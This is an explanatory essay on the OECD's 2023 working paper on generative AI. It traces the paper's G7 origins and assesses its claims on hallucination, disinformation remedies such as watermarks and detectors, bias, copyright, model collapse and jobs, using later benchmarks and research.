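# The OECD's 2023 paper "Initial Policy Considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence"

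## Who wrote the paper, for whom and how

*Initial Policy Considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Philippe Lorenz, Karine Perset and Jamie Berryhill, is a 39-page working paper on what generative AI might mean for governments. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt, usually a typed instruction. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the paper on 18 September 2023 as the first in its Artificial Intelligence Papers series.

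The OECD is an international organisation that had 38 member countries in 2023 and exists to promote policies that improve people's economic and social well-being. Governments steer it through a Council and committees, while a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the research and drafting. According to the OECD, a working party of government delegates gives direction on AI to a Secretariat team called the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. The OECD's best-known work on AI is its 2019 AI Principles, which it calls the world's first intergovernmental standards on AI.

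"Initial Policy Considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence" is an OECD working paper, published in a series that also includes policy papers. It offers analysis for officials to consider but does not bind any government.

Perset ran the OECD's AI unit and the Policy Observatory when the paper came out. Berryhill was an AI policy analyst there and had already written about AI in the public sector in *Hello, World* (2019). Lorenz's name comes first on the paper. The library catalogue EconBiz lists him as its author and the other two as contributors, but that may only be a cataloguing habit.

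### The G7's request

The OECD published the paper in 2023, when governments wanted advice on generative AI quickly. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in less than three months, the South China Morning Post reported. Governments sought advice partly through the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), which Japan chaired that year. The group's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they recognised a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term" and planned further talks that would draw on OECD analysis.

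Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and spoke more urgently of a need "to immediately take stock". They again encouraged the OECD to consider doing analysis. They also started the Hiroshima AI Process by telling their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another international body.

The OECD's web page *Generative AI Issues* wrongly places the Hiroshima summit in April 2023. The summit ran from 19 to 21 May, and the leaders issued their communiqué on 20 May, as the G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit* archive confirms. The OECD probably confused the summit with the ministers' meeting at Takasaki. The topics it attributes to the summit (governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation, responsible use) are the ones the ministers listed at Takasaki, and Japan's Ministry of Internal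 Affairs and Communications counted Takasaki as one of the summit's ministerial meetings.

The same page is also the main evidence for whom the paper was meant. It shows the cover of the paper by Lorenz and colleagues and mentions an OECD report on generative AI from September 2023, meant "to inform discussions by G7 ministers". But the OECD published two reports on generative AI that month, and there is better evidence that the other one was meant for the ministers.

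That other report is the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is based mainly on a questionnaire in which the OECD asked G7 members about the opportunities and risks they saw in generative AI, and it presents their answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The OECD Secretariat drafted the report in July and August, using input from the Hiroshima working group. It was published on 7 September, and G7 ministers met online that day and endorsed it by name. According to the G7 (2023) statement from that meeting, the members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety, and the benefits they hoped for included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

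The questionnaire report records the concerns that seven governments stated, while the paper is an analysis by Lorenz and two co-authors. The paper came out eleven days after the ministers had met. A draft may well have reached them earlier, and the G7 talks went on into the autumn, so the OECD's statement could be true of both documents. But only the questionnaire report visibly figures in the ministers' decisions. In the paper's abstract, the OECD describes a wider readership, saying the paper aims to support "decision makers" in dealing with generative AI.

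The Hiroshima AI Process soon moved beyond taking stock. At the September meeting, the ministers committed to guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders issued a joint statement on the process on 30 October 2023. A framework for organisations to report on their practices followed in February 2025 (OECD, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

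### The expert meetings

The OECD had begun work on these questions before the G7 asked it to. On 20 October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT's release, Perset and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, held a closed session on future AI risks. The guests included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to the OECD's summary, they discussed language models that invent credible-sounding information. They also worried that AI systems would train on ever poorer data produced by other AI systems, which the summary calls a "vicious cycle". The OECD later used the same phrase for this worry on its generative AI page.

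At an OECD conference on AI and work in late March 2023, a panel discussed where AI might go over the next decade. The speakers named dangers including opaque systems and a development race among companies and governments, according to the OECD's *AI Foresight*. In April the OECD held two workshops on AI futures and generative AI. At a forum on 19 April, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, gave talks, and the Secretariat presented a new report on the technology and policy of language models. The OECD's *AI Futures* page has recordings from the forum.

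The meeting with the clearest tie to the G7 took place online on 31 May, eleven days after the leaders' communiqué. In *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), the OECD describes it as a response to the G7's mandate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official, co-chaired it. Fourteen experts took part, one of them an OECD economist and another listed only for written contributions. The OECD asked them how governments might set rules for the controlled release of powerful models and how to measure the quality of the models' output; how regulators can experiment in ways that help both countries and companies; and how to measure generative AI's abilities against those of people, and its effects on society and jobs. The answers ranged from testing before release to labels on AI-made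 content, and the participants did not agree on all of them.

The roundtable drew on the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures, which was still being formed. The group held its first proper meeting on 13 July 2023, under the same three co-chairs and with 54 members from at least 21 countries. The OECD (2023) lists a wide mix of participants, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk; Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute; and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They disagreed about how much effort should go into artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) and how much into the harms of narrower systems already in use. They agreed that the group should respect such differences and not force a consensus.

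It is hard to say how much of this went into the paper. Perset and Berryhill both attended the July meeting, but Lorenz is not listed as attending. The OECD's summaries of the October session, the March panel, the roundtable and the July meeting do not mention the paper. It is also not among the outputs that the OECD planned for the Expert Group, which were meeting summaries, a review of research on AI futures, a report on AI and work, and a final "capstone" report. The group discussed a questionnaire in July, but it was for the experts themselves and was unrelated to the one sent to G7 members. The meetings and the paper seem to have been separate work done at the same time in the same part of the OECD. Ideas probably passed between them, though the published record doesn't show which ones.

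In its online summary of *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (2023), the OECD draws on its 2023 Employment Outlook for jobs and on a 2020 World Intellectual Property Organization paper for copyright. The illustrations also come from outside the OECD, and include the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4 and a simulation in which AI agents live in a small world like that of the computer game *The Sims*.

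### What the paper covers

The OECD's summary of the paper covers five themes in increasingly cautious wording. The OECD says that generative AI "is being developed and adopted rapidly", influences the quality and accessibility of information, and introduces new problems for intellectual property. It says that the technology *could* affect labour markets on a large scale, and says only that people are discussing the longer-term paths, with their risks and benefits. This is a reasonable ranking of the evidence available in 2023, when chatbots' factual errors were easy to observe but their effect on employment over a decade had not been measured.

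The abstract also credits generative AI with "transformative potential" in education, entertainment, healthcare and scientific research. In healthcare, for example, researchers who want to train a system to read medical scans often have too few scans from real patients. A generative model can produce artificial scans to add to them. The OECD says on its generative AI page that this helps improve accuracy where patient data are scarce, but it also warns there that such models could bring biases into medical research and leak private data.

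### The technology in plain words

The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in its flagship report on the digital economy, cites the paper by Lorenz and colleagues when it defines generative AI. One example can illustrate a few other terms that come up throughout the debate. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, and the chatbot replies that they met in April 2023.

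The chatbot runs on a large language model, which a developer has trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In April 2023 the OECD described language models as, at their core, "statistical predictors of the next word". The model uses the question and the answer so far to give every possible next word a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the answer so far is "The leaders met in Hiroshima in", and the model gives "May" a probability of 70%, "April" 20% and everything else the remaining 10%. If the program draws words at random according to those probabilities, about one answer in five will have the wrong month, "April", and will read just as smoothly as the correct answers.

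Modern models can do this well largely because of the transformer, a design that researchers introduced in 2017 and the "T" in "GPT". A transformer learns how the words in a passage relate to one another. It can also process them in parallel, which let developers build far larger models than before.

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. It might follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training in which people's ratings of outputs steer the model towards the answers they prefer. Typically, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. For the Hiroshima question, raters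 might see "April 2023" next to "some time in the spring of 2023, but I'm not certain". A rater who looks up the date will mark down the first answer, but one who doesn't may well prefer it because it is crisp and sounds confident. RLHF therefore steers a model towards true answers only as far as raters can recognise them.

The April answer is a hallucination, a convincing but false output that a model gives without its user intending to deceive. The OECD explains on its generative AI page that this can happen when the training data do not contain the correct answer. That can't be the only cause, because the right date for Hiroshima is in thousands of documents and a program that picks words by probability can still produce the wrong month.

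What to call the false date depends on how people then use it. A teacher who believes the chatbot and copies "April" into a handout spreads misinformation, which is false content passed on without intent to deceive. By the same definition, the OECD's own web page spread misinformation too. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A propagandist might have a chatbot write a thousand posts claiming that the leaders met secretly in April, weeks before the official summit. In that case the model hasn't malfunctioned, since it has produced what the user asked for. A more accurate model would prevent the teacher's mistake but wouldn't stop the propagandist.

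## False content, bias and copyright

Lorenz and colleagues worry about false content largely because people are poor at telling AI's work from a person's, according to Griffiths's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *OECD paper on initial policy considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The harm can reach individuals and whole societies, especially on scientific questions such as vaccines and climate change, and where politics is already polarised. False content can spread this harm widely because AI makes it cheap to produce. One person with a chatbot can write more fake news articles in an afternoon than a roomful of writers could, and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2025) describes AI as a means to create and spread disinformation "faster, less expensively, and more easily".

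By 2023 there was decent evidence for the claim about human judgement. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security surveyed 3,002 people in Germany, China and the United States between June and September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They used AI to make portraits, news articles and audio recordings of literary texts. The Decoder reported that in every country, and for every type of material, most people thought the AI's work was made by a person. Other researchers found that people could identify AI writers only about half the time, according to Route Fifty's *People can only tell if AI wrote something 50% of the time* (2023), which is no better than guessing if half the texts come from AI.

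Identifying who wrote a text is a different skill from judging whether it is true. A false article about vaccines is just as false when a person wrote it, and a reader can check its claims without knowing the author. A blog post on the OECD's AI site explains why authorship still matters. Institutions govern how people write laws, scientific articles and news reports, and they maintain standards of accuracy and discourage libel. Readers rely on these institutions without thinking about it, so they give the same trust to fluent text that nobody stands behind.

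It is harder to establish that easily produced content leads to public harm. The OECD (2023) summary of the May roundtable counts manipulated content among the biggest risks of generative AI and warns of serious political and economic effects "at scale". For that to happen, people have to see the content, believe it and act on it. Generative AI makes false content easier to produce, but posts that nobody reads do no damage, and a propagandist who already has plenty of lies may gain little from having more. AI probably helps more with tailoring, such as rewriting one false claim for twenty different audiences in their own languages. A survey of whether people recognise AI content doesn't measure how often such content changes their minds or votes.

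According to Griffiths, the paper suggests four technical measures: larger models, models that provide evidence and sources, watermarking, and systems that detect synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made by AI).

### Larger models

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With more parameters and more training text, it can hold more facts, so there should be fewer questions it can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that separately measures how many questions a model can answer and what it does when it can't answer one.

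Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal to answer counts as zero. Many other tests don't penalise mistakes, so a company that trains its model to score well on them is in effect training it to guess. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

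The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered partially or refused to answer. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses were false.

In the 2025 results, larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but size much less reliably reduced guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got a better overall score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis gives two figures, 26% and 28%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were over three times as high.

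A year later, models answered far more questions correctly, but they still differed widely in how often they guessed instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed wrongly on 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra still ranked second of all models for factual accuracy.

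The published scores also give a rough picture of how two of the best models handle 100 hard questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10. Its hallucination rate was therefore nearly 70%, higher even than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59 right and only 5 wrong. Fable gave more correct answers, but Carbon would be much safer for someone who can't check them.

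Guessing can also fall quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean much, since Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October. Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. So the suggestion to build larger models was half right. Larger models do answer more questions correctly, but whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer seems to depend more on how its developer trains it.

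### Models that cite evidence

When a model cites evidence, the program around it searches the web or a set of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then uses these passages, as well as its parameters, to generate an answer with links so a reader can check it.

This can go wrong at each stage. The model may search for the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that is asked about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a technical standard) and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. The model may also misreport an accurate source. The European Broadcasting Union found in 2025 that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of test cases, regardless of language or region. Finally, the source may be wrong. A chatbot that took the date of the Hiroshima summit from the OECD's misdated page would give a wrong answer with a link to a respected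 international organisation, and most readers would see no reason to check further.

Developers can test for the second kind of mistake by comparing the answer with its source. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of 120 tasks from 24 practice areas, which now checks each piece of work against the documents the AI received. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard is stricter and more useful than checking whether an answer has footnotes. Citations help most when readers want the truth and are willing to open the sources, but they do very little against disinformation, because the people who make it can cite each other's fake articles.

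### Watermarks

Digital watermarks are changes to AI-made text or media that software can detect but people can't notice. In one common method for text, the program uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before it picks each word, and makes the words in one half slightly more probable. A person who doesn't know the key will use the favoured words about half the time, or about 100 times in a 200-word passage, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a detector with the key counts 140, that is too many to plausibly be due to chance.

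The method is less reliable on short texts. In a 20-word post, the same proportion would be 14 favoured words, and about 6% of human posts would reach that by chance. Rewording also weakens the watermark. If someone asks a second model to reword the passage, most of the marked words are replaced and the share of favoured words falls back towards half. The most serious limitation is that a watermark appears only if the developer's software adds it. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can skip that step, and people who want to hide that their text is machine-generated have the most reason to do so.

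Developers can also attach a label to the file. Adobe's image generator Firefly adds labels with the date and the tools used, which Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, compares to "nutrition labels". The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a consortium of technology and media companies, has a common standard for such records. The Mozilla Foundation distinguishes disclosures that people can see from those that only machines can read. Anyone can crop out a visible label, and a screenshot does not copy the hidden record.

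Labels of this kind may prove more useful on genuine material. A news agency that signs its own photographs lets readers confirm that a picture came from the agency, and this doesn't depend on forgers' cooperation. Neither a label nor a watermark shows whether content is true, because an accurate AI translation would also be marked and people can write falsehoods without AI.

### Detectors

Detectors are meant to recognise AI content that has no mark. Many text detectors measure perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a language model rates each word on average. A passage has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, and 100 if it gave every word a probability of one in a hundred. Language models tend to choose probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI.

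Many people also write predictably. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that detectors often wrongly accuse human writers and disproportionately flag non-native English speakers, because common words and structures lower a text's perplexity. People who do use AI can make it harder to detect by editing the text or asking the model for more literary language.

Even a detector that looks accurate can do a lot of harm when people wrote most of the texts it checks. In a hypothetical example, AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused students did nothing wrong. A platform might accept that error rate when deciding which posts a moderator should look at first, but a university shouldn't treat a flag as proof of cheating.

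### Whether the remedies are enough

Griffiths quotes the paper as saying that these measures are "widely expected to be insufficient" and that the scale of the problem calls for new approaches. That judgement has held up for deliberate disinformation, and better engineering won't change it, because all four measures depend on somebody's cooperation. Careful developers will train their models to admit ignorance and will add watermarks, and honest users will leave the watermarks in place, but a propagandist can choose a model without these safeguards.

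Hallucination looks easier to reduce than the paper's verdict on the four measures together might suggest. Nobody is trying to defeat the remedy, and developers can measure their progress. A rate of 4% on hard questions is achievable, though several of the most knowledgeable models hallucinate far more often. The remaining difficulty is partly commercial, because a model that often answers "I don't know" can seem less impressive than one that always has an answer.

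People who work on disinformation have reached a similar view of technical fixes. Verdict reported that speakers at an OECD conference, held ahead of the many national elections of 2024, discussed why existing approaches had fallen short and generally felt that eliminating disinformation may be impossible. They wanted watermarks and records of origin alongside media literacy and more openness from private companies.

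That broader approach became OECD policy on 17 December 2024, when the organisation's Council adopted the Recommendation on Information Integrity. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, though members are expected to do their best to follow them. Under this one, governments should work to make the public more resilient, make platforms and media more transparent and diverse, and give public institutions clear mandates and enough resources.

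To build resilience, the OECD recommends that governments teach media and information literacy from early childhood to university, train teachers for it and offer it to adults. Lessons should cover the risks and opportunities of AI-generated content and how to evaluate sources. Governments should also share what they know about hostile campaigns, including examples and target audiences, as far as they can without exposing their sources.

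The emphasis on judging sources makes sense because people are bad at guessing who or what wrote a text. Pupils who learn to ask where a claim came from can still use that habit when fakes improve, unlike the trick of looking for six-fingered hands in pictures. But the approach is slow and leaves much of the work to the reader.

The Recommendation's preamble also states that policies should not lead to more government control of information, and that governments damage information integrity when they spread disinformation. The concern about government control is relevant to the paper because the OECD's web summary of it calls for policies "to monitor and verify the content generated by AI", and a system for verifying content could be misused to suppress it. The OECD's Public Governance Committee has to update the Council on progress within two years of the Recommendation's adoption, by mid-December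 2026.

### How stereotypes get into the output

A model can also mislead without stating anything false. In the paper's example, a model links typically female names with stereotypically female roles. A language model can pick up this bias without anyone programming it, because it learns which words tend to appear together, and its training text contains many stories in which Emily is the nurse and James is the surgeon.

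A model's output can be more biased than its training data. Suppose that Emily is the nurse in 80% of the hospital stories in the training data, and the model learns that proportion exactly. If the program picks words at random according to their probabilities, Emily will be a nurse in about 80% of new stories, but if it always picks the most probable word, she will be a nurse in all of them. This is one way a model can "amplify" a bias, a danger that the OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* mentions. The same association would do more damage in a tool that sorts job applications, where many employers might use the same model and reject the same people.

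The two summaries of the paper seem to conflict on whether human feedback helps. The OECD's web page lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, along with embedded biases, as something that allows AI systems "to perpetuate discriminatory content". Griffiths lists fine-tuning through human feedback among the remedies, with research, auditing, and more inclusive and better curated training data.

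Training on human ratings can reinforce stereotypes or reduce them, because it passes on the raters' judgement. If the raters see nothing odd about stories in which Emily is always the nurse, their ratings will leave the stereotype alone or reinforce it. If the developer asks them to compare stories that differ only in the characters' names, and to mark down answers that change the job with the name, the same training discourages the stereotype. Raters may also disagree. If two raters in ten belong to a group that an answer demeans, and they reject it while the other eight prefer it, a system that learns to predict the typical rater's choice will learn that the answer is good. Developers can recruit more varied raters or give more weight to those an answer affects, but someone still has to decide whose objections count, which isn't a technical question.

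The web summary's wording is still a little unfair to human feedback. A model trained without it would take its stereotypes straight from the training data. Feedback gives developers a second chance to correct those stereotypes, though they may not use it well. Feedback also tends to work best on the kinds of prompts that raters have seen, so a model may give a balanced answer to a direct question about women in medicine and still make Emily the nurse in a bedtime story.

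### Copyright

Whether developers may train models on protected works without permission is contested in both Europe and the United States, as the OECD notes. In the United States it depends mostly on "fair use", an exception for which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. AI companies argue that training is transformative because it creates something new, while many authors and artists reply that the result competes with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) counts several dozen lawsuits. In February 2025 a federal court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival research tool, though the tool was not generative AI. In June 2025 two judges in California sided with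 AI developers on the training itself, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although the judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated books. These trial-court rulings don't bind other judges. The US Copyright Office predicted in May 2025 that some training will count as fair use and some won't, which is probably still the safest guide for 2026.

The law on who owns the output is more settled, at least when no person contributed anything creative. In March 2025 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to have copyright, noting that the term of protection runs from the author's death and that the law provides for the author's widow or widower. The OECD's web summary also says that most jurisdictions deny copyright to works that AI generates on its own, but suggests that the rights could go to someone else, such as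 the system's programmer. Under the American rule, nobody holds copyright in such works. Cases where a person and an AI system both contributed are harder. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author, and it compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. Critics compare AI to a camera instead, because photographers have been able to hold copyright in their pictures since an 1884 Supreme Court case. The office has registered hundreds of works with AI-made parts, but protects only what the human added. For one graphic novel, that meant the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the pictures. The OECD expects that legal systems will eventually have to recognise AI-generated works, whereas the Copyright Office sees no need for a new law and would leave the details to the courts.

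## The near-term outlook for the technology and for jobs

In its summary of the paper by Lorenz and colleagues, the OECD wrote that generative AI was advancing at a "highly accelerated rate" and that it did not expect a slowdown soon. That expectation has held up well. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems did only slightly better than chance on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023 but outperformed human experts by 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025, according to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

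### The 7% projection

The OECD also cites a projection that generative AI could raise global output by 7% in ten years. Its summary gives no source, but the figure matches one the investment bank Goldman Sachs published in spring 2023. The bank's economists analyzed job tasks and estimated that about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some automation by AI, and that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work in most of those. They also assumed that businesses would adopt the technology widely and that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

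The 7% is a total over ten years, not an annual rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 34% larger after ten years. If AI adds 7% to its size by then, it is about 44% larger, equivalent to growth of 3.7% a year. That would be a large effect for a single technology, though it would not make growth explosive.

Goldman Sachs counted its ten years from widespread adoption, whereas the OECD wrote "in the next 10 years" in its summary, which would mean by 2033. The two periods could therefore end several years apart. In *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, part of the OECD's 2023 Employment Outlook, Broecke (2023) put the share of firms using AI below 10%, though about a third of large firms had adopted it.

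The projection also depends on AI making people more productive, and early trials of this had mixed results. Hobbs and colleagues cite experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, experienced developers became about 20% slower, although they believed the tools had sped them up. These trials used tools from early 2025 or before, and today's are far better. But the second trial is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask workers whether AI saves them time. Even in 2033 it will be hard to tell whether the 7% projection was right, because nobody can observe the same world economy without AI.

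### When models learn from other models

The paper's summary also includes a less optimistic expectation for the near term, that the output of current models would shape future ones and make existing problems worse. Experts had discussed this with the OECD in October 2022 as a "vicious cycle" in which developers train new models on poor synthetic content from older ones.

Rare cases disappear first when models are trained on other models' output. Suppose a developer has 100 descriptions of patients, two of which concern a rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and generates 100 new descriptions, which become the only training data for the next model. Each new description has a 2% chance of mentioning the disease, so the chance that none does is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. If that happens, the disease is missing from the next model's training data, and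 that model can't reintroduce it.

If the disease survives the first round, the number of cases will probably have changed. With one case left, the chance of losing it in the next round is about 37%. With four left, it is under 2%, but the model now overestimates how common the disease is. After five rounds the disease has disappeared about half the time, and after ten rounds about 70% of the time. The loss comes from sampling alone, without any model in the chain making a mistake in the ordinary sense. A program that favours the most probable words would speed up the loss.

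Researchers call this "model collapse". Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. After several rounds, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Shumailov told VentureBeat, in *The AI feedback loop*, that keeping 10% of the human-written data slowed the collapse but did not stop it. This may be because a small sample often leaves out rare cases. In the patient example, a random tenth of the original 100 descriptions would miss both rare cases about four times in five.

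But developers don't usually throw away their old data when they get new data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares replacing the data in each round with adding the synthetic data to all the earlier data, including the original human data. For a simple statistical model, the paper proves that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulation keeps it within about 1.64 times its starting value. When data accumulates, each round's new data is a smaller share of the total, half in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The error each round adds is proportional to the square of that share, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... approaches about 1.64. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models.

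In 2026, synthetic data look like both a problem and a resource. Hobbs and colleagues list the growing amount of AI-generated text on the web as one reason progress might slow. They also expect training sets to keep growing until 2030, partly because models can generate and verify new data. Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 mathematics problems. If a program can check the answers and discard the 400 wrong ones, the next model learns only from correct solutions, which are better than the first model's average work.

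No program can check an essay about a rare disease in the same way, so the original worry is still reasonable for subjects where truth is hard to verify, especially recent ones that people have written little about. But it was wrong as a forecast of general decline. Models have become much better since 2023, even though the web has filled with synthetic text.

### Exposed jobs and the 27% figure

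Economists often begin with "occupational exposure", the extent to which AI can do an occupation's tasks, whether it replaces workers or helps them. Translators, for example, are highly exposed, while roofers are not. Economists can't predict from exposure alone whether translators will get more work, earn less or lose their jobs.

Earlier machines and software mostly took over routine tasks, such as assembling parts or adding up accounts. Broecke explains that AI had made most progress in abilities used in non-routine mental work, such as ordering information, memorising and deductive reasoning. The OECD therefore considered managers, scientists, engineers, lawyers and business professionals newly exposed. Early estimates that took ChatGPT into account also showed exposure in well-paid jobs that require more education than average. But the Outlook also named "bottleneck skills" that AI still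 lacked, such as complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction.

The OECD summary then says that the occupations at highest risk of automation "from AI" account for about 27% of employment. This is misleading because the 27% in the Employment Outlook covers all automation technologies, including industrial robots and ordinary software as well as AI. These occupations are largely low- and middle-skilled ones, in production and transport for example, and mostly not the professional jobs that recent AI had newly exposed. A reader who combines the two claims could easily conclude that 27% of workers are professionals whom AI will soon replace.

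The 27% is the share of workers in high-risk occupations, not a forecast of job losses. Experts rated how easily technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, and the OECD counted an occupation as high-risk if it used more than about 25 that were easy to automate. If an occupation had a million workers and machines could take over 30 of its skills but not the other 70, all one million workers would count towards the 27%, although most of what they do would still need a person. The measure also doesn't account for when automation might happen, what the machines would cost or any new jobs that might appear.

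The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found in a 2025 study that one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and judged that jobs are more likely to change than to disappear, according to Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*. The ILO's figure is close to the OECD's by coincidence, since the ILO counted exposure to generative AI alone, while the OECD counted high risk from many technologies.

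Broecke found little evidence that AI had reduced employment as of 2023. Any effect might have been delayed, because few firms used AI and those that did may have preferred to wait for workers to quit or retire.

### The advice on skills and worker protection

According to the OECD, organisations should make people aware of emerging skills gaps and help them improve their skills and develop new ones. Governments should protect workers' rights and well-being. The summary also recommends openness towards AI and efforts to prevent "anxiety around misperceptions".

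The last part is the weakest. Broecke reports that about 20% of workers surveyed in finance and manufacturing were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs within ten years. According to the OECD's summary, people who already work with AI worry more than others. If the fear came mainly from misunderstanding the technology, the people who use it would probably worry less.

The advice on skills has aged better. Greathouse cites a 2026 survey by America's National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. Training can help someone meet that requirement, but it can't help much if the employer has stopped hiring beginners. The Employment Outlook had a wider set of proposals, including collective bargaining and laws on AI at work. Broecke mentions "algorithm negotiations" between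 unions and employers, though they had signed only a few agreements by 2023.

### How much more AI can do

The research organisation METR measures AI's abilities by the length of the tasks it can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks.

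METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its results do not show that AI can now do every job that takes a person three or four working days. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than an experienced employee who knows it well. Success half the time is also a low standard for most employers. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%.

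Models also do better when a computer can check the answer. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

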